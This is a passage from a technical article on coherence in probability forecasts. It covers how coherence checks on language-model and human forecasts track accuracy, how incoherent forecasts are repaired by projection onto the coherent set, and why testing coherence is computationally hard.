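| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
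| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

General ability explains some of this, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, because better models are both more coherent and better at forecasting. They also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and got 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined coherence scores correlated more strongly with the Brier scores in all four columns. But a correlation of 0.49 among 12 independent forecasters would have a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.83, and these forecasters weren't independent, since several were the same model with a different prompt.

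Cond and CondCond are the only checks with correlations of at least 0.69 in every column. But, Cond and CondCond have the three highest correlations in the news arbitrage column, and they are also the only three checks that a constant forecast of 50 percent fails. Perhaps weaker models hedge towards 50 percent, which would help them pass the other checks. Like Cond and CondCond, ExpEvidence involves conditional probabilities, but its correlations range from −0.11 to 0.77, so involving conditional probabilities isn't enough to make a check informative.

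Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score across their 15 models. They warn that models trained on data containing the outcomes may look more accurate than they are. Memorizing outcomes would also improve coherence, so it could create a correlation without any forecasting skill. The best Brier score was 0.1966, so no model had memorized most of the outcomes, but the scores are close enough that a little leakage could change the ranking. The correlation may also be unusually high because next-day returns are so hard to predict that careless probabilities are one of the few things that can make one model score worse than another.

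Across the seven models for which Potash reports averages, incoherence and error have a rank correlation of about 0.85. But there are exceptions. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent on average, but Gemini's average error was 0.73 in log-odds and GLM's was 0.41.

Coherence can also indicate accuracy in human forecasters. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, cites earlier research in which giving more weight to the more coherent judges made pooled probabilities more accurate.

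### Comparing one model's answers

General ability can't explain a correlation across a single model's answers. Potash found that a model's direct answer tended to have a larger error when the residual, the log-odds gap between the direct and recomposed answers, was larger. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was below 0.1.

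Potash calls part of this relation mechanical. The residual can't exceed the sum of the errors in the direct and recomposed answers, so a large residual means that at least one answer is far from the correct probability. In the earlier textile plant example, the direct answer of 0.4 and the recomposed answer of 0.307 are 0.41 apart in log-odds, so their errors add up to at least 0.41 whatever the correct probability is.

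Most of the correlation could be mechanical. If the two answers had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the size of the residual would have a correlation of about 0.46 with the size of the direct answer's error, by arithmetic alone. Potash's figures lie on either side of this value, though the comparison is rough because they are rank correlations. A large residual is still a useful warning, as a disagreement between two thermometers would be, but it needn't reflect any deeper connection between coherence and knowledge.

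The warning also doesn't indicate which answer to trust. Among items with residuals above 0.5, the recomposed answer was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini but only 28 percent for Haiku.

A model's confidence may warn of mistakes as well as its coherence does. Chen and Li kept the half of the cases in which a model's two answers were closest together and measured the loss from its mistakes. The loss was lower than in a random half for two of their four models, but lower than in the most confident half only for Jev.

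### Checking for a plausible worldview

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* argues that logical checks catch only very bad forecasters, because frontier agents, which research each question on the web before answering, rarely fail them outright. The article gives no failure rates, and results from Yuan and colleagues suggest otherwise. GPT-5.1 with web search had a mean squared error of 0.047 on negation in their tests, so its probabilities for an event and its complement typically summed to about 0.22 above or below 1. For partitions with three or more parts, the sum was typically off by about 0.47. FutureSearch uses newer models that spend several minutes on each question, so both findings could be correct for the agents they describe.

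FutureSearch's alternative is to look for forecasts that are logically compatible but absurd together. Suppose an agent gives an 8 percent chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7 percent chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 87.5 percent chance that it invades Austria. A sensible repair would raise the 8 percent a little and cut the 7 percent a lot.

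To apply this at scale, a reviewing model groups related questions into themes and revises forecasts that don't fit together. It works in date order, so each revision draws only on questions the agent could already have seen. An agent's revision score is the average number of percentage points its forecasts are moved per question. On 1,430 questions, nine agents' revision scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their Brier scores. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision (0.96 points) and was the most accurate, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most (2.04 points) and was the least accurate. Opus 5's training data ended close to the dates of the questions, so it could have included some outcomes. FutureSearch tested for such leaks and found none, but still treats Opus 5's result as provisional.

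The coherence score statistically separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score separated 22. Andrews and Sarkar found a larger difference, with guaranteed profit separating 101 of 105 pairs and the Brier score separating 32. This makes coherence a more precise measurement, but not necessarily a better guide to accuracy, since the length of models' answers could also separate them very reliably.

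Besides coherence, the worldview test measures how far the reviewer agrees with the forecasts. The Austria forecasts don't violate probability theory, so the reviewer needs to know something about Austria to reject them. This reliance on the reviewer's knowledge helps to explain why the score tracks accuracy, and why the revised forecasts had better Brier scores for all nine agents (significantly better for four). It also means that the test will miss any mistake that the reviewer shares with the agent, such as a misjudgment about how a war or a technology will develop.

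### Forecasts that resolve years ahead

The usual ways of measuring accuracy don't work for long-range questions. Testers can grade a model on past questions only if the outcomes came after its training data ends. As FutureSearch points out, a ten-year question with a known answer must date from ten years ago, and every current model has read about the decade since. Testers could instead wait ten years for a new question to resolve, but the model will be obsolete by then.

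Researchers can score coherence immediately, however far in the future the questions resolve. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve in 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The one forecaster they tested, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, failed 49 percent of the negation checks and 66 percent of the Cond checks. They call these scores the best available proxy for long-term forecasting ability but warn that "many caveats apply". *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used the same checks to grade its 8-billion-parameter model, and found that training on questions with known answers reduced arbitrage violations by 15 percent overall but worsened results on the negation checks.

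All the evidence linking coherence to accuracy in real forecasts comes from short horizons. Andrews and Sarkar found a correlation for the next trading day, and Paleka and colleagues and FutureSearch found correlations for questions that resolve within weeks or months. The link could weaken over longer periods, because a forecaster that misjudges how fast the climate or the economy will change over a decade can answer every related question coherently and still get them all wrong.

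In Andrews and Sarkar's long-range test, incoherence was no greater at ten years than at two, even though a share's volatility, which determines how likely each range is, should be harder to predict over ten years.

For long-range forecasts, incoherence is a better reason to reject a forecaster than coherence is to trust one. Serious incoherence proves that some of the forecasts are wrong by at least a known amount, whatever the horizon. Coherence rules out only that kind of error. It is most useful for choosing among forecasters that have already done well on short-term questions about the same subjects and that don't give extreme probabilities to things they can't know. Anyone who records several models' forecasts on the 2028 questions now will soon be able to check whether the more coherent models were more accurate.

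### When coherence becomes the target

Measures often stop tracking quality once people optimise for them, a problem called Goodhart's law. Coherence is vulnerable because a model can improve its coherence score without learning anything about the world. It can move its forecasts towards 50 percent, move them all to 0 or 100 percent, or calculate its probability for "not A" by subtracting its probability for A from 1.

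Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them more coherent. Their program asked the model related questions, treated its answers as market prices, and replaced the original answer with the price after an arbitrage trader had traded. Negation and paraphrase violations fell, and fell further when the program repeated the process. Accuracy didn't reliably improve, and neither did coherence on checks the program hadn't used. The correlation between coherence and accuracy across models therefore doesn't mean that making a given model more coherent will make it more accurate.

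Making forecasts more coherent can make them less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile groups of related forecasts without special training, it removed every violation they measured but worsened the Brier score by 4 percent. Whether accuracy improves depends on how the forecasts are changed. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) shows that, for suitable measures, some ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, although greater coherence does not always mean greater accuracy. One way that always works is to move to the nearest coherent list of forecasts, with closeness and accuracy both measured by squared differences.

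Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary generate new checks that it expects the model to fail, and keeping part of any benchmark secret. These measures would make it harder to memorise patterns. However, a forecaster that is certain of one arbitrary, consistent set of outcomes would still pass every check, and only questions with known outcomes could expose it. If developers use the worldview test to select agents that need little revision, they will favour agents that agree with the reviewer, even where the reviewer is wrong.

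## Repair by projection onto the coherent set

Projection replaces a list of forecasts with the nearest coherent list. This improves accuracy using only the logical relations between the events, without knowledge of the subject or the outcomes.

### A gain in every world

Let p be the list of forecasts, c the nearest list in the coherent set, and w any world, written as zeros and ones. The total squared error of p in that world is |p − w|², which is the Brier score multiplied by the number of forecasts. The theorem is that, for every world w,

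|c − w|² ≤ |p − w|² − |p − c|².

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance that the forecasts move. The proof has two steps.

1. **No world lies on p's side of c.** Otherwise a short step from c towards that world would give a coherent list closer to p, as in the proof of de Finetti's theorem. In symbols, (p − c)·(w − c) ≤ 0.

2. **Expand the error.** Since p − w = (p − c) − (w − c), the original error |p − w|² equals |p − c|² + |c − w|² − 2(p − c)·(w − c). By the first step, the last term can only add to the total, which gives the inequality.

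The rain forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 become about 0.567, 0.667 and 0.233, at a squared distance of 0.0033.

| World | Total squared error before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both | 0.8900 | 0.8867 | 0.0033 |
| Boston only | 0.6900 | 0.6867 | 0.0033 |
| New York only | 0.4900 | 0.4867 | 0.0033 |
| Rain in neither | 0.8900 | 0.8200 | 0.0700 |

The first step of the proof assumes only that w is in the coherent set, so the inequality holds for any coherent list, including the correct probabilities. The repaired forecasts are therefore closer to the correct probabilities than the originals were, even if we don't know what those probabilities are.

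If a list f is coherent, no other list does at least as well in every world. Because f is coherent, f = Mπ for some distribution π over worlds. For any other list g, the error averaged over worlds with weights π is higher than that of f by |g − f|², so g must do worse than f in at least one world.

Changes other than projection can lower the error in every world. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to another that the first event implies. The coherent pair 0.6 and 0.9 has a lower error in all three worlds, and so does the projection, 0.75 and 0.75. But the first pair reduces the error by only 0.035 in its worst world, while the projection reduces it by at least 0.08 in every world. No other list has a larger worst-case reduction than the projection c. If π is a distribution over worlds that produces c, replacing p with any list g reduces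 the error by |p − c|² − |g − c|² on average. The reduction in the worst world can't exceed this average, which is at most |p − c|², the reduction that projection guarantees.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers the total error of a set of forecasts, so individual forecasts can get worse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts about a candidate, who is given a 0.40 probability of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 0.50 probability of winning by at least 5 percent. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. Projection moves both forecasts to 0.45.

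| Correct probabilities | Squared errors before | Squared errors after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0025 and 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0 and 0.04 | 0.0025 and 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.025 |

In the second row, the first forecast was exactly right and projection made it less accurate, although total error still fell from 0.04 to 0.025. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a repair that ignores the quality of each forecast can transfer error from one question to another. Projection is useful here to someone who will act on both forecasts, but it is not guaranteed to help someone who cares only about the first.

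This matters when a tester adds questions to a set just to expose inconsistencies, then scores only the original ones. Yuan and colleagues did this on ForecastBench and found that projection improved the Brier score by 2.8 percent, although the theorem did not guarantee an improvement.

Projection can also rule out possible outcomes. Forecasts of 0.45 for both margins imply that the candidate has no chance of winning by 3 percent. In the rain example, the repaired forecasts give zero probability to a dry day in both cities. This follows from the theorem. The average gain over the worlds, weighted by a distribution that produces c, is |p − c|². No world gains less than that, so any world that gains more must have a weight of zero. The largest gains therefore come in worlds that have zero probability under the repaired forecasts, such as the fourth row of the rain table.

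Moving slightly further into the coherent set avoids this. Forecasts of 0.475 and 0.425 leave a 5 percent chance of a win by between 1 and 5 percent. Their total error is still lower than the original pair's in every world, though the guaranteed improvement falls from 0.005 to 0.00375. But the forecasts give no reason to choose 5 percent over 2 or 10, so someone has to make that judgment.

### Other scoring rules

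The same argument works for other proper scoring rules if we change the measure of distance to match. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for a forecast of x when the event happens, and s(0, x) the penalty when it doesn't. Predd and colleagues define the function

φ(x) = −x s(1, x) − (1 − x) s(0, x),

which is minus the penalty that an honest forecaster expects. This function is convex for every proper score. The matching distance, the Bregman divergence, is

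d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

The divergence measures how far the curve φ lies above its tangent at x when both are evaluated at y. For the Brier score, φ(x) is x² − x and the divergence is (y − x)². For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities.

The penalty for a forecast of x equals the divergence from the outcome to x, plus the penalty for a perfect forecast, which doesn't depend on x. Reducing the divergence therefore reduces the penalty by the same amount. If c is the coherent list that minimises the total divergence d(c, p), replacing p with c reduces the total penalty by at least d(c, p) in every world. With the logarithmic score, this guaranteed reduction is the arbitrage profit that Paleka and colleagues use as a measure of incoherence, and the repaired forecasts are the prices at which their trader stops trading.

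The choice of distance can matter a lot. Suppose a football forecaster gives 0.6 to a home win, 0.7 to a draw and 0.05 to an away win. Euclidean projection changes these to 0.45, 0.55 and 0. This reduces the total squared error whatever the result, but the logarithmic penalty becomes infinite if the away team wins. The projection that matches the logarithmic score subtracts the same amount from each forecast's log-odds and gives 0.432, 0.542 and 0.026.

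Predd and colleagues require the score to be continuous, to add up over events, and to give the best expected result only to forecasters who report their true beliefs. They leave open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous scores. The logarithmic score also needs special treatment when a forecast is exactly 0 or 1. If a model gives 0 to both an event and its complement, the divergence is infinite for every coherent pair, so minimising it can't identify a better forecast, even though better ones exist, such as 0.5 for each. A language model that often answers 0 or 100 percent can easily produce such cases.

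Most Bregman divergences are asymmetric, so minimising d(p, c) instead of d(c, p) can give a different list. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, points out that only minimising d(c, p) guarantees greater accuracy.

### Giving some forecasts more weight

Ordinary projection treats all forecasts as equally reliable. We can instead minimise a weighted sum of squared changes, with larger weights on the more reliable forecasts so that they move less. Predd and colleagues cover this case because they allow a different scoring rule for each event, and the Brier score multiplied by a constant is still proper.

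Projection has a statistical interpretation that suggests how to choose the weights. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that the Euclidean projection is the maximum-likelihood estimate if each forecast equals a coherent probability plus random noise with the same variance. If the variance differs between forecasts, the natural weight for each forecast is one divided by the variance of its noise. A forecast with half the typical error of the others would get four times the weight.

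Suppose the Boston forecast gets a weight of 4 and the other two each get a weight of 1. The adjustments must still remove the excess of 0.1, but the Boston forecast moves a quarter as far as each of the others. The result is 0.589 for Boston, 0.656 for New York and 0.244 for the joint forecast.

The guarantee now applies only to the weighted error. If it rains only in New York, the weighted total falls from 1.570 to 1.566, but the ordinary total rises from 0.490 to 0.525. Projection with badly chosen weights can make forecasts worse by the standard a user cares about. Equal weights are the safe choice for someone who will judge the results by the ordinary Brier score. Unequal weights are justified only by evidence that some forecasts are more reliable.

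Repeating a question gives it more weight. Suppose a tester asks three times for the chance of a win by at least 5 percent and gets 0.50 each time, but asks once for the chance of a win by at least 1 percent and gets 0.40. If all four answers count separately, projection moves both forecasts to 0.475, instead of the 0.45 it would give if each question counted once.

### Repairing a few forecasts at a time

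The direct way to compute a projection is to list all the worlds, and there can be 2ⁿ of them for n basic events. The general problem is NP-hard. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues avoid solving it directly by dividing the forecasts into small overlapping groups, such as an event with its negation, or "A and B" with A and B. Their algorithm projects the forecasts in one group at a time, leaving the rest unchanged, and cycles through the groups until the forecasts converge.

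The lists that are coherent within one group form a convex set that contains all the worlds, so the theorem applies to each small projection. Therefore, no step increases the total squared error in any world, and someone who stops early keeps the gains made so far.

But the final list may not be the projection. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6 to ten centimetres of snow, 0.4 to any snow and 0.4 to no snow. The first forecast shouldn't exceed the second, and the last two should add up to 1.

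| Step | Ten centimetres | Any snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Repair the first two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Repair the last two | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| True projection | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.467 |

The algorithm stops after two steps because both rules now hold. The first step lowered the forecast for ten centimetres to 0.5, and no step raised it again after the second step raised the forecast for any snow. If the algorithm starts with the last two forecasts instead, it converges to the true projection. In general, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues guarantee convergence to the projection only when all the rules are equations. A variant called Dykstra's algorithm also handles inequalities, by storing earlier corrections and undoing those that later steps make unnecessary.

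The more serious limitation is that the final list may still be incoherent. The algorithm ensures only local coherence, meaning coherence within each group. If the groups were pairs, the algorithm would not change the rain forecasts, because any two of them are compatible. With larger groups, it catches more conflicts but takes longer to repair each group.

Repairing forecasts in small groups can work well in practice. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues repaired 1,598 forecasts about shares in about ten seconds on a 1 GHz computer, while an earlier method took several hours. Repairing each person's forecasts separately gave an average Brier score of 0.273, compared with 0.272 for exact projection.

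### Pooling several forecasters

When several forecasters answer the same questions, or one model answers them several times, we can repair each set of probabilities and then pool them, or pool them first and then repair the result. Pettigrew asks when the order matters. In one example, two experts forecast whether the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives a probability of 0.5 that it will and 0.1 that it won't, and Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6.

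Pettigrew considers two kinds of repair. Euclidean projection adds the same amount to both of an expert's forecasts, while rescaling divides both by their total. Rescaling is also a projection, but it uses a generalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of Euclidean distance. Of the two pooling methods, linear pooling takes a weighted average of the experts' forecasts, while geometric pooling raises each forecast to the power of its expert's weight, multiplies the results across experts and rescales the products. The table shows the final probability of a pandemic in 2019 when Amira has a weight of 0.4 and Benito 0.6.

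| Pooling | Repair | Repair first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Euclidean | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Linear | Rescaling | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Geometric | Rescaling | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Geometric | Euclidean | 0.458 | 0.496 |

Linear pooling matches Euclidean projection, and geometric pooling matches rescaling. Pettigrew proves that these are the only matches within a large family of Bregman divergences.

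Averaging forecasts and then applying Euclidean projection gives the same result as projecting first, but this can fail when there are three or more possible results. Pettigrew's formula for the projection adds the same amount to every forecast, which can produce negative probabilities, whereas true projection stops at zero. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen. One forecaster gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and another gives 0, 0 and 1. Projecting first and then averaging gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, while averaging first and then projecting gives about 0.317, 0.317 and 0.367.

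| Method, with equal weights | Forecasts | Total squared error if the first event happens | If the third event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 0.45, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.655 |
| Repair, then average | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Average, then repair | 0.317, 0.317, 0.367 | 0.702 | 0.602 |

Averaging before repairing is safer because the theorem then applies to the average, so the repaired list scores better than the average in every world. Repairing first has no such guarantee and does worse than the plain average if the first event happens. Averaging first also gives the coherent list with the smallest average squared distance from the forecasters' lists. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a blog post by Pettigrew, credits this approach, the "coherent approximation principle", to Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi.

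Geometric pooling has a different advantage. If all the forecasters update on the same news, pooling before or after the update gives the same result, which isn't generally true of linear pooling. But when events overlap, the result can depend on which events are included. In another of Pettigrew's examples, two coherent experts give probabilities for a pandemic in 2019, in 2020, in neither year, and in either year. Pooling the first three and adding the results for 2019 and 2020 gives 0.743 for "either year". Minimising the average divergence over all four gives 0.728, although the fourth question adds no information. With linear pooling and squared distance, both methods give 0.7.

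### Tests on people's forecasts

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested their algorithm on five sets of human forecasts. Each person gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 combinations, such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The table gives average Brier scores.

| Forecasters and subject | Original | Each person repaired | Averaged only | Pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 business students, shares | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
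| 31 students, economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| 29 basketball fans, one game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| 36 basketball fans, another game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| 17 homeowners, property and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts improved the scores by 9 to 19 percent. The theorem guarantees that repair will help but not by how much, so the finding is the size of the improvement. In four of the five sets, most of the improvement in the pooled forecasts came from averaging. The exception was the forecasts about shares, where the questions were drawn from more events and fewer people would have answered the same ones.

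The students' original share forecasts were worse than answering 0.5 to everything, which scores 0.25, and the pooled and repaired ones were only slightly better. Some of the improvement could therefore come from moving extreme answers closer to 0.5. We can check this with a second measure, the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for those that didn't, which is zero if every answer is 0.5. Repairing each person's forecasts raised this difference in all five sets, from 0.064 to 0.109 for the shares, so repair also improved how well the forecasts separated true events from false ones. The difference was smaller for pooled forecasts than for individually repaired ones in four of the five sets.

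Later studies used larger groups or gave some people more weight. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd, Osherson and Kulkarni let experts skip questions and reported accuracy competitive with that of rival methods. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues applied the approach to nearly half a million forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. They found that weighting people by two measures of likely credibility significantly improved accuracy over unweighted repair, with a similar running time.

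*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) focuses on the probability of a single yes-or-no event. It measures each person's incoherence from their forecasts on several related questions, and gives more coherent people more weight. Unlike projection, this weighting has no guarantee, and it helps only if the more coherent people also know more about the subject.

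These results don't indicate how much projection would help a current language model. Projection can do little to improve forecasts that are already nearly coherent. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about shares typically needed to move by at most about 0.2 percentage points to become coherent, and moving a forecast that far can't change its squared error by more than 0.004.

### Moving part of the way

Full coherence may be impossible to achieve when there are many linked questions, but De Bona and Staffel argued in 2017 that partial repair still helps. If a forecaster moves any part of the way along the straight line to the nearest coherent list of probabilities, accuracy improves in every possible world and incoherence falls. Their result requires a convex scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

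For squared error, moving the forecasts a fraction λ of the way from p to c reduces the total error by at least λ(2 − λ)|p − c|² in every world. Each equal step toward c adds less to this guaranteed reduction than the one before. Moving a tenth of the way guarantees 19 percent of the reduction guaranteed by moving all the way, and moving halfway guarantees 75 percent.

This argument supports only one path and doesn't show that a less incoherent list is always better. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails, and another gives 0.9 to heads and 0.15 to tails. The second forecaster is much less incoherent, but if the coin lands tails, their total squared error is 1.53, compared with 0.68 for the first.

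Moving toward the nearest coherent forecast guarantees a lower squared error, but another move can have a lower expected error. Konek returns to the forecaster who gives 0.2 to both heads and tails while knowing that the coin lands heads 20 percent of the time. Moving halfway to the nearest coherent pair gives 0.35 and 0.35, which reduces the total squared error from 0.68 to 0.545 whichever way the coin lands. Moving halfway to the known chances gives 0.2 and 0.5, which raises the error to 0.89 if the coin lands heads but lowers the expected error to 0.41.

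Moving towards the nearest coherent pair can also lead to worse decisions. In Konek's example, one option pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while the other loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The second option is better when the probability of heads is below one third. A forecaster who relies on the forecast of 0.2 for heads chooses it, with an expected payoff of 4.6. Raising that forecast to 0.35 switches the choice to the first option, which has an expected payoff of only 3.8 under the original forecast.

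Staffel had also argued that partial repair has practical value because it reduces exposure to Dutch books. Konek proposes replacing Dutch book exposure with "guidance value", which is based on how far the actions chosen using a forecast fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions the forecaster might face. Guidance value is a proper scoring rule, so every incoherent list of probabilities has a coherent alternative that guides action better in every world.

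Accuracy and guidance value may be measured by different scoring rules, and so favour different repairs. Konek gives a condition under which the two rules are similar enough for one small move to improve both scores in every world. The Brier score satisfies this condition when paired with either the logarithmic or the spherical score, but the logarithmic and spherical scores don't always satisfy it when paired with each other. For example, when the forecast is 0.9 for an event and 0.2 for its complement, no small move is guaranteed to improve both of those scores. Konek proves the result only for one event and its complement, and doesn't fully defend the similarity condition.

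Another objection is that later updating can undo the gain from repair. Suppose the forecaster in the rain example learns that Boston stayed dry. The new probability of rain in New York should be the old probability of rain in New York but not Boston, divided by the old probability that Boston stays dry. The original forecasts give (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25, which is impossible. The repaired forecasts give (0.667 − 0.233)/(1 − 0.567), which is exactly 1 before rounding. If New York then stays dry too, the repaired forecaster has a squared error of 1 on New York. Ignoring the news and keeping the original forecast of 0.7 would have given an error of 0.49.

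This happens because projection gave zero probability to a dry day in both cities, and no later evidence can raise a zero probability under this rule. Setting aside 5 percent for that outcome and scaling down the probabilities of the other worlds would lower the updated forecast to 89 percent. But that change breaks the original guarantee, because the total error on the three initial forecasts would rise from 0.89 to 0.95 if it rained in both cities. With a language model, it is usually easier to ask all the remaining questions again with the news included, then repair the new answers.

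## Why full coherence is hard to compute

The exact tests and repairs described so far start from a list of worlds. The rain forecasts have only four worlds, but k basic events with no logical links between them have 2ᵏ, so 60 such events have more than a billion billion. A cleverer method might avoid the list, but complexity theory, which studies how running time grows with problem size, gives strong reasons to doubt that any method is fast on every set of forecasts.

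### Probabilistic satisfiability

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. In studies, each gene appears in 60 percent of patients. Patients would then have an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of the genes, but the doctor's hypothesis requires an average of at least 2, so no probability distribution over combinations of genes fits both the hypothesis and the studies.

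Computer scientists call the general problem of checking coherence probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. An instance is a list of formulas, built from basic events with "and", "or" and "not", and a probability for each. The forecasts are coherent exactly when some distribution over worlds gives every formula its stated probability. George Boole posed the problem in 1854, and Nils Nilsson brought it to AI research in 1986.

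### Why a few worlds are enough

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A distribution listed over all 2ᵏ worlds is too long to be such a proof. But Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that any n coherent forecasts can be matched by a distribution that gives positive probability to at most n + 1 worlds. Such a distribution can be found by removing surplus worlds one at a time.

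1. Write each world as its column of M with an extra 1 at the end, so that every column has n + 1 entries.
2. If a distribution uses more than n + 1 worlds, their columns are linearly dependent. Some numbers δⱼ, not all zero, make the sum of δⱼ times column j equal to zero in every entry.
3. Add tδⱼ to the weight of each world j. The forecasts don't change, and because of the extra 1, neither does the total weight. Raise t from zero until some weight reaches zero, and drop that world.
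4. Repeat until at most n + 1 worlds remain.

If 100 forecasts about 300 basic events are coherent, 101 of the 2³⁰⁰ possible worlds are therefore enough to reproduce them. Someone given these worlds and their weights can check each forecast by adding up the weights of the worlds where its formula is true and comparing the total with the forecast.

Incoherence, unlike coherence, probably has no general form of proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A Dutch book is a short list of n stakes, but confirming that it always wins requires ruling out a loss in as many as 2ᵏ worlds. If every incoherent set had a proof that could be checked in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

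### Why the problem is NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some world makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three basic events or their negations with "or", as in "A or B or not C".

A 3-SAT problem becomes a coherence test if we forecast a probability of 1 for every clause. If some world makes all the clauses true, putting all the weight on that world produces these forecasts. Conversely, *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2010) points out that any distribution that gives every clause a probability of 1 can put weight only on worlds where all the clauses hold. The forecasts are therefore coherent exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. This makes PSAT NP-hard, and since it is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

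Probabilities add difficulty beyond that of the logic. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved that PSAT stays NP-complete when every clause has at most two parts, although ordinary satisfiability is then easy. For example, five radio stations may be arranged in a ring, where neighbours never broadcast at the same time because their signals would interfere. Each neighbouring pair gives a rule of the form "not this station or not that one", and all five rules hold if every station is silent.

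Suppose a forecaster gives each station a probability of 0.45 of being on air at noon. Every neighbouring pair passes, since 0.45 + 0.45 is below 1. But at most two of the five stations can broadcast at once, so coherent probabilities add up to at most 2, and these add up to 2.25. A bettor who sells one ticket on each station at these prices takes in 2.25 and pays out at most 2. In a larger network, the highest equal probability a forecaster can coherently give every station is 1 divided by the network's fractional chromatic number. In 1981, Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that this number is NP-hard to compute.

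Complicated rules can make even a single world hard to find. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (Preto, Fermé and Finger, 2022) studies an observer who forecasts what the players in a game will do, such as a small brewery predicting the prices of two larger rivals. The observer assumes that the game will end in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own action, so the worlds are the equilibria. In one of the paper's games, Bob plays his third action in every equilibrium where Alice plays her second. A forecast of 1/3 for Alice's action and 1/4 for Bob's is therefore incoherent, but the observer can't tell this without working out the equilibria. For some classes of games, deciding whether any equilibrium of this kind exists is NP-complete, and testing coherence is then NP-complete too.

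### Conditional forecasts

A stated conditional probability does not make the yes-or-no test harder. If a forecaster gives q for "B given A", a distribution has to satisfy P(A and B) − q × P(A) = 0. Since q is known, this adds one linear equation in the weights of the worlds. The equation also holds whenever A has probability zero, so a tester must handle that case separately. Repair is harder than testing because q may change, so the equation multiplies two unknowns, q and P(A).

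Testing for coherence itself becomes a nonlinear problem when conditions compare conditional probabilities that nobody has stated, as in "B is more likely given A than D is given C". In *A Logic for Reasoning about Probabilities* (1990), Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo proved that the problem is NP-complete for linear statements about unconditional probabilities. For statements about conditional probabilities, they gave a method that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, which places the problem in PSPACE.

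Finger cites them for a stronger claim, that combining different conditional events makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which would place it among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. Their theorem shows only that the problem is in PSPACE. It translates the problem into a statement that certain real numbers exist, and nobody has shown that deciding such statements is PSPACE-hard.

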